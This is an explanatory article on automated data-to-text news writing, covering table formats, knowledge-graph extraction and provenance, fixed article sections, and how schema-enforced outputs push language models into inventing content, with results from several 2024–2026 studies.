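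Table layout also caused errors. In a table of the 2014 Senate elections, one cell held the names, parties and vote shares of all four Alaska candidates. The smaller Llama 2 model ignored these and described the national result, most of which was not in the input. It gave an accurate summary after the researchers put each candidate in a separate row, with columns for party and vote share. Other layout problems included column headings that were only "+" or "−", and lists of names in which models tended to treat the first person as the winner.

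Repairs of this kind reduced errors by 52% and 76% in two sizes of Llama 2 on 40 difficult tables. In two T5 models, which are older, they reduced errors by 62% and 57% on 210 examples. The researchers chose examples that had already produced errors, so the benefit for ordinary tables may be smaller.

When formats carry almost the same information, the choice between them tends to make only a modest difference. In *Prompting for Numerical Sequences*, Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2024) had a model write market comments from Japanese share prices supplied in ten formats. With ten examples in the prompt, plain rows scored 10.5 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, compared with 10.4 for a Python dictionary (a notation much like JSON), about 9.1 to 9.3 for full sentences and 8.5 for HTML, the markup used in web pages. The researchers had expected sentences to work well because models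 learn mainly from prose. These scores measure resemblance to comments written by people, so they don't show which format produced the fewest errors.

For Harlow, a newsroom may as well use JSON, because six fields take up little space. Length matters for a basketball game with more than 450 plays, where JSON repeats every field name for each play and makes the input five or six times as long as the log. Rows brought most of the improvement at about twice the log's length.

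### Newer models and smaller tables

Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, tested models from 2025 on five kinds of data. According to their account, an earlier test on the same data had found at least one error in 76% to 86% of the texts that several small open models wrote. Song and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to count errors, and people's rankings of the systems largely agreed with it. The table shows the average number of errors per text:

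| Task | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3, large (32B) | Qwen3, small (1.7B) | Small, after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions from Wikidata facts | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Ice hockey reports | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.38 | 0.03 |
| Phone descriptions | 1.05 | 0.49 | 1.22 | 0.87 |
| Chart captions | 0.53 | 0.99 | 2.11 | 0.36 |
| Weather forecasts | 0.76 | 2.53 | 6.10 | 4.47 |

Hockey reports averaged 0.37 errors, far fewer than the nine or more in a basketball report, but the tasks were not equally hard. The hockey data averaged only 335 tokens per game. The weather data averaged about 3,300, and writing a forecast means comparing many values to summarise how several measurements change over time. Weather was the hardest task for all the Qwen models in the table.

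The last column shows the effect of distillation, in which a large model writes texts from records and a small model learns from those texts. The large model had first trained on WebNLG, the collection of facts and texts described earlier. Song and colleagues also had it write from parts of records, which gave the small model simpler examples. This worked better overall than collecting five times as many real records. Training the small model on WebNLG alone was much less successful, and the errors per weather forecast rose from 6.10 to 16.66.

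A model can also avoid errors by writing less, so Song and colleagues checked how much of the data each text covered. The distilled models covered more than other models of the same size, which means that writing less does not explain their lower error rates.

Another way to simplify the task is to divide up the tables before the model writes, as Chiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-of-Text*, did for sports reports. Their system works in stages:

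1. A language model looks at the tables and chooses operations, such as selecting certain columns, filtering rows, sorting or counting.
2. A Python program carries out each operation, producing a smaller table.
3. The model may divide each smaller table again, down to a set depth, and then writes a short passage about each final piece.
4. The model merges the passages into one report.

Three annotators checked the reports against the tables and counted how many claims the tables supported and how many they contradicted. The ordinary prompt in this comparison gave the model everything at once and told it to reason step by step.

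| Sport | Ordinary prompt: supported / contradicted | Tree-of-Text: supported / contradicted | Human reporter: supported / contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badminton | 3.67 / 2.33 | 8.22 / 1.00 | 3.78 / 0.78 |
| Basketball | 10.22 / 2.11 | 13.33 / 0.44 | 9.00 / 0.44 |
| Baseball | 13.44 / 1.67 | 7.11 / 0.89 | 6.67 / 0.33 |

In badminton and basketball, dividing the tables gave more correct facts and fewer wrong ones. In baseball, contradictions fell from 1.67 to 0.89, but supported facts also fell by about half. With either method, about 11% of the facts annotators counted were wrong, so the baseball reports had fewer errors only because they contained fewer facts.

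The paper is from 2026, but its main model, GPT-4o-mini, came out in 2024. In additional badminton tests, the larger GPT-4o was no more accurate, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did far worse, with only 49% of the facts in its reports matching the tables, compared with 98% for GPT-4o-mini. Table format again had a limited effect. Accuracy was within one percentage point for comma-separated values, values separated by vertical bars, and HTML, but dropped to 92% for Markdown, a simple text notation. HTML took more than three times as long and cost more than three times as much as comma-separated values. These figures come from a very small collection of matches.

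Dividing the tables increased the time needed to produce a badminton report from 7 seconds with the ordinary prompt to 29, and made it about seven times as expensive. The reports also became long-winded. One account of Akane Yamaguchi's win over Chen Yufei in an All England semi-final got both set scores right, then listed how often each type of shot had occurred. The human reporter wrote that Yamaguchi would play An Seyoung in the final the next day.

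### Why simpler statements have fewer errors

News depends on data that no model has seen in training. To test whether models make more errors on such data, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025), in *FreshTab*, collected Wikipedia tables from February to May 2025, after the models' training data ended. They compared these with an older collection that was available when the models were trained, keeping the same mix of subjects. Human annotators found fewer errors in what models wrote about the new tables than about the older ones.

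This was partly because the models made simpler statements about the new tables. From the older tables, they wrote sentences such as "3 episodes have ratings above 16%." From the new ones, they wrote sentences such as "France is in qualifying group D," which restates one cell. To count the episodes, a model has to read every rating, compare each with 16% and keep a running total. If a model read each cell correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would read a whole 20-row column correctly only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), and it could still miscount.

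Superlatives carry a further risk, because a table can support them only if it includes everything being compared. One model wrote that *Bird* had won the most awards of any film at a festival, but the table listed only *Bird*'s own awards. Similarly, Harlow's record supports "Revenue was $412 million" but not "Harlow had the biggest revenue in its industry", because it contains no other companies.

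A model can therefore make fewer errors by making safer statements as well as by reading tables accurately. Onderková and colleagues noticed that when models could choose what to write, Google's Gemma 3 chose simple statements more often than the others did, which raised its scores. The models made more errors on a second set of new tables, drawn equally from sport, politics, culture and other subjects. In the older collection, 73% of the tables were about sport, so its results may overstate how well a model will do on a wider range of news.

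The results also depend on the method of counting. TAPEX, a program that judges whether a table supports a statement, rated the models lower on the new tables, but people did not. Its correlation with human judgements was 0.11, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. A language model acting as judge reached 0.53.

### Omission

A model could avoid nearly all errors about Harlow by writing only "Harlow Foods reported revenue of $412 million." Such a report would be faithful but would omit the growth, the forecast and the fall in the share price. Detecting omissions requires a separate measure, such as coverage, the proportion of required facts that appear in the text.

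Omissions were more common than errors in the earlier Wikipedia research. The larger T5 model made factual errors in 11% of its texts and left out information in another 29%. Reiter reports in *Well structured input data helps LLMs* that when the researchers restructured the data tables, errors fell but omissions increased, and the reasons for the increase were unclear. A newsroom that counted only errors would have missed it.

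A model has more facts to leave out when a report is longer. *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on seven tasks, including writing biographies from lists of facts, sales reports from tables of transactions, and news articles that had to include a set of statements. Models were given more facts when they were asked for longer texts. On the biographies, the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, conveyed 89% of the facts on average. Sales reports were much harder because they required calculations, and the best score, which combined coverage and correctness, was 36 out of 100.

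Xiao and colleagues also examined 1,400 outputs from Qwen3-32B. Omitted facts made up 12.7% of the failures they found, calculation errors 10.0% and invented facts 2.2%. Some of the seven tasks, such as correcting computer code, were unrelated to reporting, so these proportions won't apply exactly to news. Still, when a model is given a long list of facts, it seems to omit some more often than it invents new ones.

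Software can find a fact that is in the record but missing from the text by checking that each required field appears. It cannot do this for a fact that the record never contained. On 8 September 2024, Alex Morgan, who had won two World Cups with the United States, played her last professional soccer match, a 4–1 loss for the San Diego Wave. According to ABC News' *Alex Morgan says goodbye in San Diego to crowd of 26,500*, she had announced three days earlier that she was pregnant and retiring. She captained the team and left the field after 13 minutes to an ovation.

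The sports broadcaster ESPN had begun publishing AI-generated reports on the league that same week. Its 215-word report on the match described the goals and named Morgan's teammate Kennedy Wesley as the standout player but did not mention Morgan, as Awful Announcing (2024) pointed out. The site acknowledged that everything in the report might well be accurate. ESPN had also published an article about Morgan by one of its writers, linked beside the automated report, and it added her to the report the next morning.

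ESPN said its system worked from "event data and/or transcripts" but did not specify which it used for a particular match. Event data would normally record that Morgan went off in the 13th minute, but it would record an ordinary substitution the same way. The model could not have learned of her retirement during training either, because the announcement was only three days old. A transcript of the broadcast probably would have mentioned it. Presenting the same event data as JSON would not have added that information.

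ESPN had promised that a human editor would review every report. Awful Announcing could not tell whether the editor had missed Morgan's absence or decided that it didn't matter. Editors can also introduce mistakes. Front Office Sports' *ESPN Blames Human for Headline Error in AI Article* (2026) describes a basketball report whose headline named the losing team as the winner, an error ESPN attributed to an editor.

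A newsroom could add a field for a player's final match, but as with Netflix's subscriber numbers, the next big story may depend on a different fact that has no field. Harlow's record, for example, has no field for product recalls. If the company recalled its best-selling soup on the morning of its results, a model could report every figure correctly and still leave out the recall, which most readers would need to know about.

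## Knowledge graphs as the source of facts

Harlow's record has no field for product recalls, but a newsroom could store a recall as a separate fact and connect it to the company. A knowledge graph stores facts this way. Like the facts in WebNLG, each is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Harlow Foods, owns, Tilbrook Soups). The subjects and objects are mostly entities, which are particular companies, people, places, products or events. Software can move between triples that share an entity, for example from Harlow to its subsidiary and then to what the subsidiary has done. In a drawing of the graph, the entities are points called nodes and the relations are arrows called edges.

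### Five facts about Harlow Foods

Suppose that Tilbrook Soups buys its cans from Orrin Canning. Both companies are as invented as Harlow.

| | Subject | Relation | Object | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | Harlow Foods | reported quarterly revenue of | $412 million | 24 October | Results statement |
| t₂ | Harlow Foods | owns | Tilbrook Soups | Since 2019 | Annual report |
| t₃ | Tilbrook Soups | recalled | Tilbrook tomato soup | 24 October | Regulator's notice |
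| t₄ | Orrin Canning | supplies cans to | Tilbrook Soups | Since 2022 | Orrin's website |
| t₅ | Orrin Canning | closed | Delby plant | 20 October | Local newspaper |

Any one of these triples supports a copied sentence, such as "Tilbrook Soups recalled its tomato soup on 24 October." Combinations of them support sentences that appear in none of the sources:

- "A Harlow subsidiary recalled a soup on the day Harlow reported its results" (t₁, t₂ and t₃).
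- "Orrin Canning, which supplies a Harlow subsidiary, closed a plant on 20 October" (t₂, t₄ and t₅).

Somebody still had to enter the recall, but nobody had to foresee it and create a field for it. An editor can use the dates to see what happened first, and the sources to give more weight to a regulator's notice than to a supplier's website.

The graph does not support "The closure of Orrin's plant led to the recall." A path runs from the plant through Orrin and Tilbrook to the soup, but its edges record only that Orrin closed the plant, Orrin supplied Tilbrook, and Tilbrook recalled the soup. They don't even show that the recalled soup came in Orrin's cans.

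A triple has no room for a date or a source, so the graph stores these under an identifier for the triple, such as t₃. A model may still leave them out of its text. In tests for *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), a missing year accounted for more than half of the faulty summaries from OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini, and for more than four in five of those from a DeepSeek model. If Harlow had sold Tilbrook in 2023, an article that ignored the dates would connect the recall to the wrong owner.

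### From documents to sentences

People can enter triples by hand, but many recent systems use a language model to find them in documents. The whole process has five steps:

1. **Extract.** A model reads a passage, such as the regulator's notice, and lists the triples in it.
2. **Merge.** Software decides that "Harlow", "Harlow Foods" and "the Harlow group" are the same company and gives them one node.
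3. **Select.** A query picks out the part of the graph that the article needs. It might take everything within two links of Harlow, which would include the recall but not the closure of Orrin's plant.
4. **Write.** A model turns the selected triples into prose.
5. **Link back.** Software attaches to each sentence the triples behind it and, through them, the source passages.

Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports*, tried the first step on annual reports from Volvo and the medical equipment maker Elekta. They gave two models the text five sentences at a time, with an ontology (a list of permitted types of entity and relation). From "EBIT margin was 3.4 (4.9)%", a model should produce the triple (EBIT margin, has value, 3.4%). Depending on the model, the report and the ontology, 0% to 4.2% of triples had a subject that was not in the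 passage, and 0% to 1.3% had an object that was not. Wesslund and colleagues suggest that subjects are harder because financial reports often leave out who did something, so the model has to guess.

Those rates probably understate the errors. The test checked that the subject and object appeared in the passage and that the relation appeared in the ontology, but not that the passage stated that relation between them. The triple (Tilbrook Soups, owns, Harlow Foods) would have passed. The test also did not measure how many facts the models missed.

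A query can miss facts in a knowledge graph when the graph stores the same person or thing under two identifiers. *GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) describes a question about when the father of a man called Aldobrandino was born. The graph had the father's name and his birth date, but under different identifiers, so the query found nothing. Wrongly merging two entities could do more damage in a newsroom. If software gave Harlow Foods and an unrelated Harlow Freight the same node, every later article could attribute one company's recalls to the other.

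El Amrani and Galárraga mainly worked on linking back. Their database returns each answer with a formula for the triples behind it, in which multiplication means the answer needs both triples and addition means either is enough. For "A Harlow subsidiary recalled a soup", the formula is t₂ × t₃. If a newspaper had also reported the recall, as t₆, the formula would be t₂ × (t₃ + t₆). The sentence would then still be supported if the regulator's notice, the source of t₃, were withdrawn, but not if t₂ were. A newsroom could use such formulas to find every sentence that depends on a withdrawn record, such as the false earthquake reports that the USGS deleted in 2015.

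In a test of 400 questions, 311 answers came with a complete trail back to the exact words in the source. The model that built the graphs and queries had access to the expected answers, so the rate for new questions may be lower. A complete trail can also lead to the wrong words. When asked which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* came from, the system correctly answered India, but the trail ended at the word "Indian" in a description of the film. Another query found the correct year a game's publisher closed without establishing that the company had published the game.

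### Writing from triples

Correct triples don't guarantee correct prose. In one example from *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026), a model received triples recording that PLS Inc sponsored a business conference called MarketMakers, but still answered incorrectly.

Jobanputra and Demberg (2025), in *Team SaarLST at the GEM'24 D2T Task*, tried to reduce such errors with symbolic retrieval. For each new set of triples, their software searches a collection of worked examples for those that share the most relations and have a similar number of triples, then adds them to the prompt. To write about Tilbrook, the model might see how a person had phrased another company's ownership and recall. The examples show the model how to word the facts, which still come from the input.

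The system took first place in a 2024 competition in which people rated texts from 1 to 7. It averaged 5.89 for leaving nothing out and 5.66 for adding nothing. The runner-up scored nearly as high for adding nothing (5.60) and did better on both sets of counterfactual triples, whose facts contradict common knowledge (5.38 against 5.14, and 5.71 against 5.53). The competing teams also used different language models, so it is unclear from the ranking how much the retrieval contributed. Jobanputra and Demberg themselves describe the remaining errors as a "reliability gap".

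Another approach is to revise the article against its facts after writing it. *NEOQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1,800 articles about fictional events, to test whether models answer questions from evidence instead of memory. OpenAI's GPT-4o first invented timelines of ten events, each with an outline of roughly 20 to 30 single-sentence facts. An entity store held an entry for each person, organisation and place, and the model added a dated line to it after every event that involved them. The entry for a fictional blogger, Selvia Renek, records that she hosted a live question session on 21 July 2024 and wrote about a certification scheme on 1 August.

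The model then produced each article in five steps:

1. It chose facts from the event's outline.
2. It wrote an article from them, using the entity store for full names and roles, at a setting that encourages variety.
3. It removed statements that it could not verify from the chosen facts, unless the text clearly presented them as hypothetical.
4. It compared the article with the facts again and added any that were missing.
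5. It marked each entity with its identifier in the store.

In an article about Harlow, the third step should delete "Customers were dismayed by the recall", and the fourth should restore the date of the recall if the first draft omitted it.

A separate model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, found 98.1% of the chosen facts in the finished articles. It found only 0.5% of the facts that GPT-4o had not chosen, although its results were inconclusive for another 7.3%. Neither result covers invented statements, which appear in no outline and which the third step is meant to remove. Glockner and colleagues also ran that step before the one that adds missing facts, so no later step removed anything the model invented while adding them.

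### Credit-risk reports from news events

A credit-risk report assesses how likely a company is to fail to repay its debts. In *Evidence-Supported Credit Risk Report Generation Using News-Centric Financial Knowledge Graph*, Jiménez-Villén, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated such reports using a graph that connects about 12,000 companies to world events. They started from an existing graph of companies, industries and subsidiaries, and added 354 events from Wikipedia's timeline of the 21st century.

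To connect the two, they filtered a collection of financial news by keyword, which left about 80,000 articles. They gave Meta's Llama 3 70B each article with the list of events, 20 events at a time. The model returned the identifiers of any events the article concerned, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. Software discarded answers with a confidence below 0.9 and any identifiers that were not on the list, then linked each remaining event to every company mentioned in the same article.

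The model writes three parts of a report, revises them to remove inaccuracies and merges them. The financial part uses four years of accounts for the company and for a competitor of similar size. The ownership part uses insiders' share dealings and information on any parent company or subsidiaries. The part on outside conditions uses events linked to the company and to other companies in its industry.

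Financial experts and an automatic judge scored reports on five companies from 0 to 1, covering both quality and hallucination:

| Company | Experts: baseline | Experts: graph system | Automatic judge: baseline | Automatic judge: graph system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska Air | 0.653 | 0.838 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| CoreCivic | 0.500 | 0.840 | 0.695 | 0.800 |
| Disney | 0.659 | 0.852 | 0.705 | 0.870 |
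| Merck | 0.668 | 0.863 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| Occidental Petroleum | 0.536 | 0.861 | 0.720 | 0.841 |

The experts clearly preferred the system's reports, but the baseline was weak. Its prompt contained only the task instructions and a description of the three parts, with no accounts, share dealings or events. Much of the improvement may come from the accounts. A test of the graph would give both systems the same accounts and give the graph to only one. Jiménez-Villén and colleagues also conclude that the system works for small and medium-sized companies, but their sample includes Disney and Merck.

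The automatic judge was unreliable at detecting invented content. For CoreCivic, a private prison operator, the experts scored the baseline 0.25 and the new system 0.90 for avoiding fabrication, while the automatic judge gave them 0.80 and 0.45.

Jiménez-Villén and colleagues tested the event detection separately on 100 human-labelled articles. About 31% of the events the model reported were wrong, and it missed about 24% of those it should have found. In one example, the text discussed Israel's ten-week-old war with Hamas, but the model reported that no event on the list matched, with a confidence of 0.9. In another, it made up the identifier 2023_1 and used a sentence from the news as the event's description, with a confidence of 0.92. The correct entry was 2023_23, the Hamas attack that began the war. Both wrong answers met the confidence threshold. Checking identifiers against the list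 catches an invented one, but not a real identifier for the wrong event.

### When a model builds the graph

An error of that last kind becomes an edge in the graph and looks like any other fact. If a model misreads the regulator's notice and extracts (Harlow Foods, recalled, all soups), an article that repeats this is faithful to the graph, and only a check against an independent source could expose the mistake. *TRIAGE* (2026) notes that in several widely used graph systems, extraction failures go unnoticed until they produce wrong answers.

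Myers, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to GDELT Through Knowledge Graphs*, compared three graphs of one news event. GDELT is a database of world news, updated every 15 minutes, that lists the people, places, events and themes in each article. They used its entries for the morning of 26 March 2024, when the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore collapsed after a container ship hit it. For one graph, they converted GDELT's tables directly, following a fixed ontology. For the other two, language models read the articles and extracted triples, using the software packages LlamaIndex and GraphRAG. The table compares some of the graphs' answers with those from an ordinary search of the articles' text.

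| Question | GDELT's tables, hand-written query | LlamaIndex graph | GraphRAG graph | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the ship called? | Name not provided | Maersk | Dali | Dali |
| On what date did the bridge collapse? | 26 March 2024 | 1:20 a.m. | 26 March 2024 | 26 March 2024 |
| How many articles did CNN publish about it? | 5 | 1 | At least 2 | 3 |
| Who is Niki Fennoy? | A person mentioned in articles | Not in the data | A city police spokesman | Don't know |

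The LlamaIndex graph contained the true triple (Maersk, chartered, container ship), but the model that answered the question may have mistaken Maersk, the shipping company that chartered the ship, for the ship itself. The GraphRAG graph had separate nodes for "DALI" and "THE DALI", and 435 of its 968 nodes had no edges, so no query could reach them from another fact. GDELT's tables were best for counting articles but lacked the ship's name. Selecting the right triples was also difficult. When Myers and colleagues replaced the hand-written query with an automatic search of the same graph, the result placed the bridge in Sri Lanka.

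The study used small models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones would probably build better graphs. But a fixed ontology makes a graph tidy and easy to query, and the contents can still be false. GDELT's own tables also contained errors, such as linking Niki Fennoy to 14 articles when only 3 of them mentioned the name.

The more important distinction is between curated and extracted graphs. In a curated graph, people enter the facts or take them from official registers, and somebody is responsible for correcting them. An extracted graph contains whatever software found in text. Estimates of how much of that is wrong vary widely:

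- In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), which describes a system that writes research reports from web pages, 2.4% of 6,014 extracted triples were faulty. Most of these were related to the evidence but not directly stated in it.
- For *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), two models checked triples from a textbook, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted. This removed 1,843 of 8,000, or 23%, probably including some that were correct.
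- For *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to quote the evidence for each triple. Between 6% and 8% of the quotations had no close match in the source, or about 1% without those from tables and figures.

Company results consist largely of tables, so the higher error rate in the climate research may be the better guide for Harlow. Even at 2.4%, a report that drew on 50 triples would contain about one faulty triple. Curated graphs also have errors, and they grow slowly, so they may not include this morning's recall. A newsroom could combine the two, as Jiménez-Villén and colleagues did, and mark the edges a model had extracted so that an editor could check those first.

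### Edges labelled "caused"

A knowledge graph stores a causal claim in the same form as a fact about ownership. Anyone can look up whether Harlow owns Tilbrook, but the triple (soup recall, caused, fall in Harlow's shares) might come from an analyst's guess, a headline or a model's reading of two neighbouring sentences. A query returns both triples in the same way, and a model can copy either one faithfully.

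In the credit-risk system, a simple rule creates such edges. If an article mentions both an event and a company, the software adds a triple stating that the event "impacts" the company. An article on Harlow's results that mentioned an election in passing would therefore produce (election, impacts, Harlow Foods). The graph has 2,391 of these edges, and the report-writing model receives them as events that affected the company. Jiménez-Villén and colleagues deduce from a sample of the graph that oil companies are particularly sensitive to climate policy and armed conflict. The edges only show that the same articles mentioned both, though the conclusion may well be true. Jiménez-Villén and colleagues suggest adding a causality check in future work.

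A model can also get the direction of a causal relation wrong. The system in *A Tale of Two Graphs* extracted a triple stating that the misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people in Middle Eastern and North African media "exacerbates" legal barriers for transgender people. After finding more evidence, it changed the relation to "results from". The new edge was still a causal claim taken from web pages. The system adds a source to an edge each time it finds the same relation, so ten articles repeating one analyst's remark would add ten sources without adding new evidence.

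One precaution is to leave causal relations out of the ontology. Wesslund and colleagues give the example of net cash described as "largely driven by investing activities". Their example ontology has no such relation, so the triple (net cash, driven by, investing activities) counts as an error even though the words are in the text. Models sometimes use unlisted relations anyway, as Llama 4 Maverick did in up to 10.6% of its triples, but software can find and reject such triples automatically.

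A newsroom that wants to keep the explanation can store who gave it. The triple (analyst at Corven Bank, blamed the share fall on, soup recall) lets an article report that the analyst blamed the recall, but not that the recall caused the fall. This is an attributed cause, a causal claim reported as the view of a named source. When a language model itself draws the causal graph for a market event, there may be no analyst to attribute the cause to.

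## Fixed sections and required fields

Fixed sections give each article the same parts in the same order, and software can make a language model follow them exactly. But a model that has to fill every section may have to invent the contents of some. For example, a newsroom may require a section headed "Why the shares moved" in every company report, even when it has no source for why Harlow's shares fell.

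### Why newsrooms fix the parts of an article

Axios, an American news company founded in 2016, built its house style around fixed labels. Axios HQ teaches the style to other organisations. Its *Understanding Smart Brevity* explains that people spend an average of 26 seconds reading an update and first want to know what it is about and whether it is relevant to them, so "What's new" and "Why it matters" always come at the top.

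AI tools already write in this format. Journalism.co.uk reworded its article *How Axios is reinventing text journalism with smart brevity* with Axios's free tool, and a person then edited the result. The published text has parts labelled "Why it matters", "How it works" and "What to watch".

Fixed sections also let an editor quickly see when a part is missing, and let software use one section in a phone alert and another in a newsletter.

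Labels become a problem when a writer has nothing to put under them. Timothy Noah was an editor at Politico, which experimented with a similar template. In a passage quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Axios and Pre-Chewed News*, he says that reporters on fast-moving stories may not have time to find out what comes next or why it matters, so they satisfy the template with "some mumbo-jumbo that can't be proven wrong". Noah dislikes the style and doesn't count such cases. With another hour, a reporter could call an analyst, but a model working only from Harlow's record would have no new facts.

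### How software enforces a form

The simplest method is an instruction in the prompt, such as "Write three sections headed What happened, Why it matters and What comes next." The model may still rename or skip a heading, so software has to check the result and prompt the model again if necessary.

For stricter control, a newsroom can write a schema that lists a form's fields, the kind of value each accepts, and which fields are required. The model must fill every required field before the software will accept its output.

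Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model is writing. As Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains, software first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at each point. The model then assigns a probability *p*(*t*) to every token *t* in its vocabulary, as usual. If *A* is the set of tokens that the grammar allows at that point, the software replaces the probability of each allowed token with

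*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) ÷ Σ *p*(*u*), summed over every *u* in *A*,

and sets all the others to zero. The next token can only come from *A*, so the finished text fits the form.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that when the feature launched in 2024, GPT-4o matched complex schemas in 100% of the company's tests, while an older GPT-4 model did so in less than 40%. The output can still fail to match the schema in a few cases, such as when the text reaches a length limit before the form is complete.

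The grammar controls only the format. It can ensure that Harlow's share price change is a number, but not that the number is −6. In *SO-Bench*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models copy information from images such as menus and charts into forms. The best models followed the schema more than 95% of the time but got the whole form right in at most about 19% of cases. Models should do far better on a company report, because reading a chart is much harder than reading Harlow's six fields and one wrong value was enough to fail a form. But following the schema is no evidence that the values are correct.

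Enforcement can also make the content harder to check. Anthropic's models can cite the source passage behind each statement, but not when JSON output is enforced. A newsroom that wants both would have to add source fields to the form.

### A required field with nothing to put in it

Suppose Harlow's newsroom uses this form, in which every field is required:

| Field | Accepts | Support in Harlow's record |
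|---|---|---|
| `what_happened` | Text | Revenue, a year-earlier figure, a forecast and the share price |
| `reason_for_share_move` | `results`, `outlook`, `company_news` or `wider_market` | None |
| `why_it_matters` | Text | None, beyond repeating the figures |
| `what_next` | Text | None |

A template then turns the chosen reason into a sentence. For `outlook`, it prints "Shares fell 6% on concerns about the outlook."

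If the record supports none of the values that a required field accepts, no model can produce a valid form without including an unsupported value. Harlow's reason field, for example, accepts four values, and the record supports none of them. A text field can avoid this problem because it also accepts sentences such as "Harlow's record gives no reason for the fall."

Constrained decoding hides the problem. Suppose that a model writing freely would almost certainly answer "unknown" and that each possible answer is a single token. The probabilities might change like this:

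| Answer | Writing freely | With constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| `unknown` | 97% | 0% |
| `outlook` | 1.5% | 50% |
| `results` | 0.9% | 30% |
| `wider_market` | 0.4% | 13% |
| `company_news` | 0.2% | 7% |

Half the time, the finished form would list the outlook as the cause, without showing that 97% of the probability had been on "unknown". The error could then spread to later fields, because the model fills them in a fixed order and uses the earlier ones as context. Under `what_next`, for example, it might write that investors will watch for a better outlook.

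Companies that sell structured-output tools warn that a schema can lead a model to fill in information the input doesn't contain. Google Cloud's *Structured output* says that marking a field as required forces the model to provide a value, and that the model relies mainly on its training data if the prompt lacks the necessary context. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* says that the model will always try to follow the schema, which can cause hallucinations when the input is unrelated to it.

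### The PhantomFill experiment

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) measured how often models invent an answer in this situation. The main test used 40 social media posts on subjects such as health, finance and parenting. Each post came with counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. Thirteen models had to report how people were reacting, so any specific answer was invented.

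Each model answered the same question about the same posts in three formats:

- **Prose.** The model wrote two to four sentences.
- **A form with escape values.** An escape value is an allowed entry that lets a model leave a field unanswered. Here it was "insufficient evidence" or `null`, the JSON marker for an empty value.
- **A form without them.** The model had to choose a sentiment from a closed list, name a minimum number of themes and supply a representative reaction.

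The table shows how often each model invented a reaction, starting with the models that did so least often in prose. Most figures come from 40 trials. A number followed by "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside it.

| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
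| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

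GPT-5.5 gave the clearest result. When it answered in prose, it nearly always explained that it had no replies to go on, and when escape values were available, it never invented anything. Without escape values, it invented content in all 40 trials, such as reporting that opinion was "mixed" and listing three themes from replies it had not been given. Only the format changed, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

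Usman concludes that forms cause hallucination in general, but the other rows give weaker support for this. Eight of the nine open models already invented a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers, which left little room for the form to raise the rate. The prose figures are also less certain than the form figures, because a language model had to judge the prose, while software scored the forms by looking for anything other than an escape value. A second judge model from another company agreed with the first 93% of the time.

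The open models made little use of the escape values. Usman writes that all nine ignored them, which is slightly too strong, since the larger Gemma model invented a reaction in only 60% of trials when it had the option. Five others were also tested under constrained decoding, where the grammar allowed an escape value in every field. In about 200 trials, they never used it for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction, but they used it 12 times for the level of controversy. In a typical case, a model called the sentiment positive, listed three themes, made up a reaction and then entered "insufficient evidence" for controversy. So some of these models could produce the escape value, but they didn't use it in the fields where it would have replaced invented content.

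### Closed lists, instructions and broken forms

A second test used 20 customer support tickets. Each listed details such as priority and the number of earlier contacts, but had a note in place of the conversation saying that nobody had transcribed the call. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing in prose or in fields with escape values, but it invented something in every trial when the fields had no escape values.

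How often the model invented an answer depended on the type of field. It had to choose the customer's sentiment from a closed list, and it invented an answer in all 20 trials. Given a high priority and three earlier contacts, for instance, it might report that the customer was frustrated. For a quotation from the customer, which was free text, it invented nothing and wrote "no quote available" in all 20 trials. For a list of complaints, it invented an answer in 3 of 20. By the same logic, `reason_for_share_move` is the most dangerous field in Harlow's form, because it's the only one that doesn't allow an answer like "not in the record".

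An instruction in the prompt did not reliably prevent inventions. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to state plainly when they had no reaction data. This had cut inventions from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the task that used prose. With the required form, it made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model. Phi-4 went from 100% to 0% by entering `null` in every field, and Opus mostly avoided inventing anything with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials, but chance is unlikely to explain four models failing every time. If a newsroom tests its instructions on prose articles and then switches to a form, the instructions could stop working without anyone noticing.

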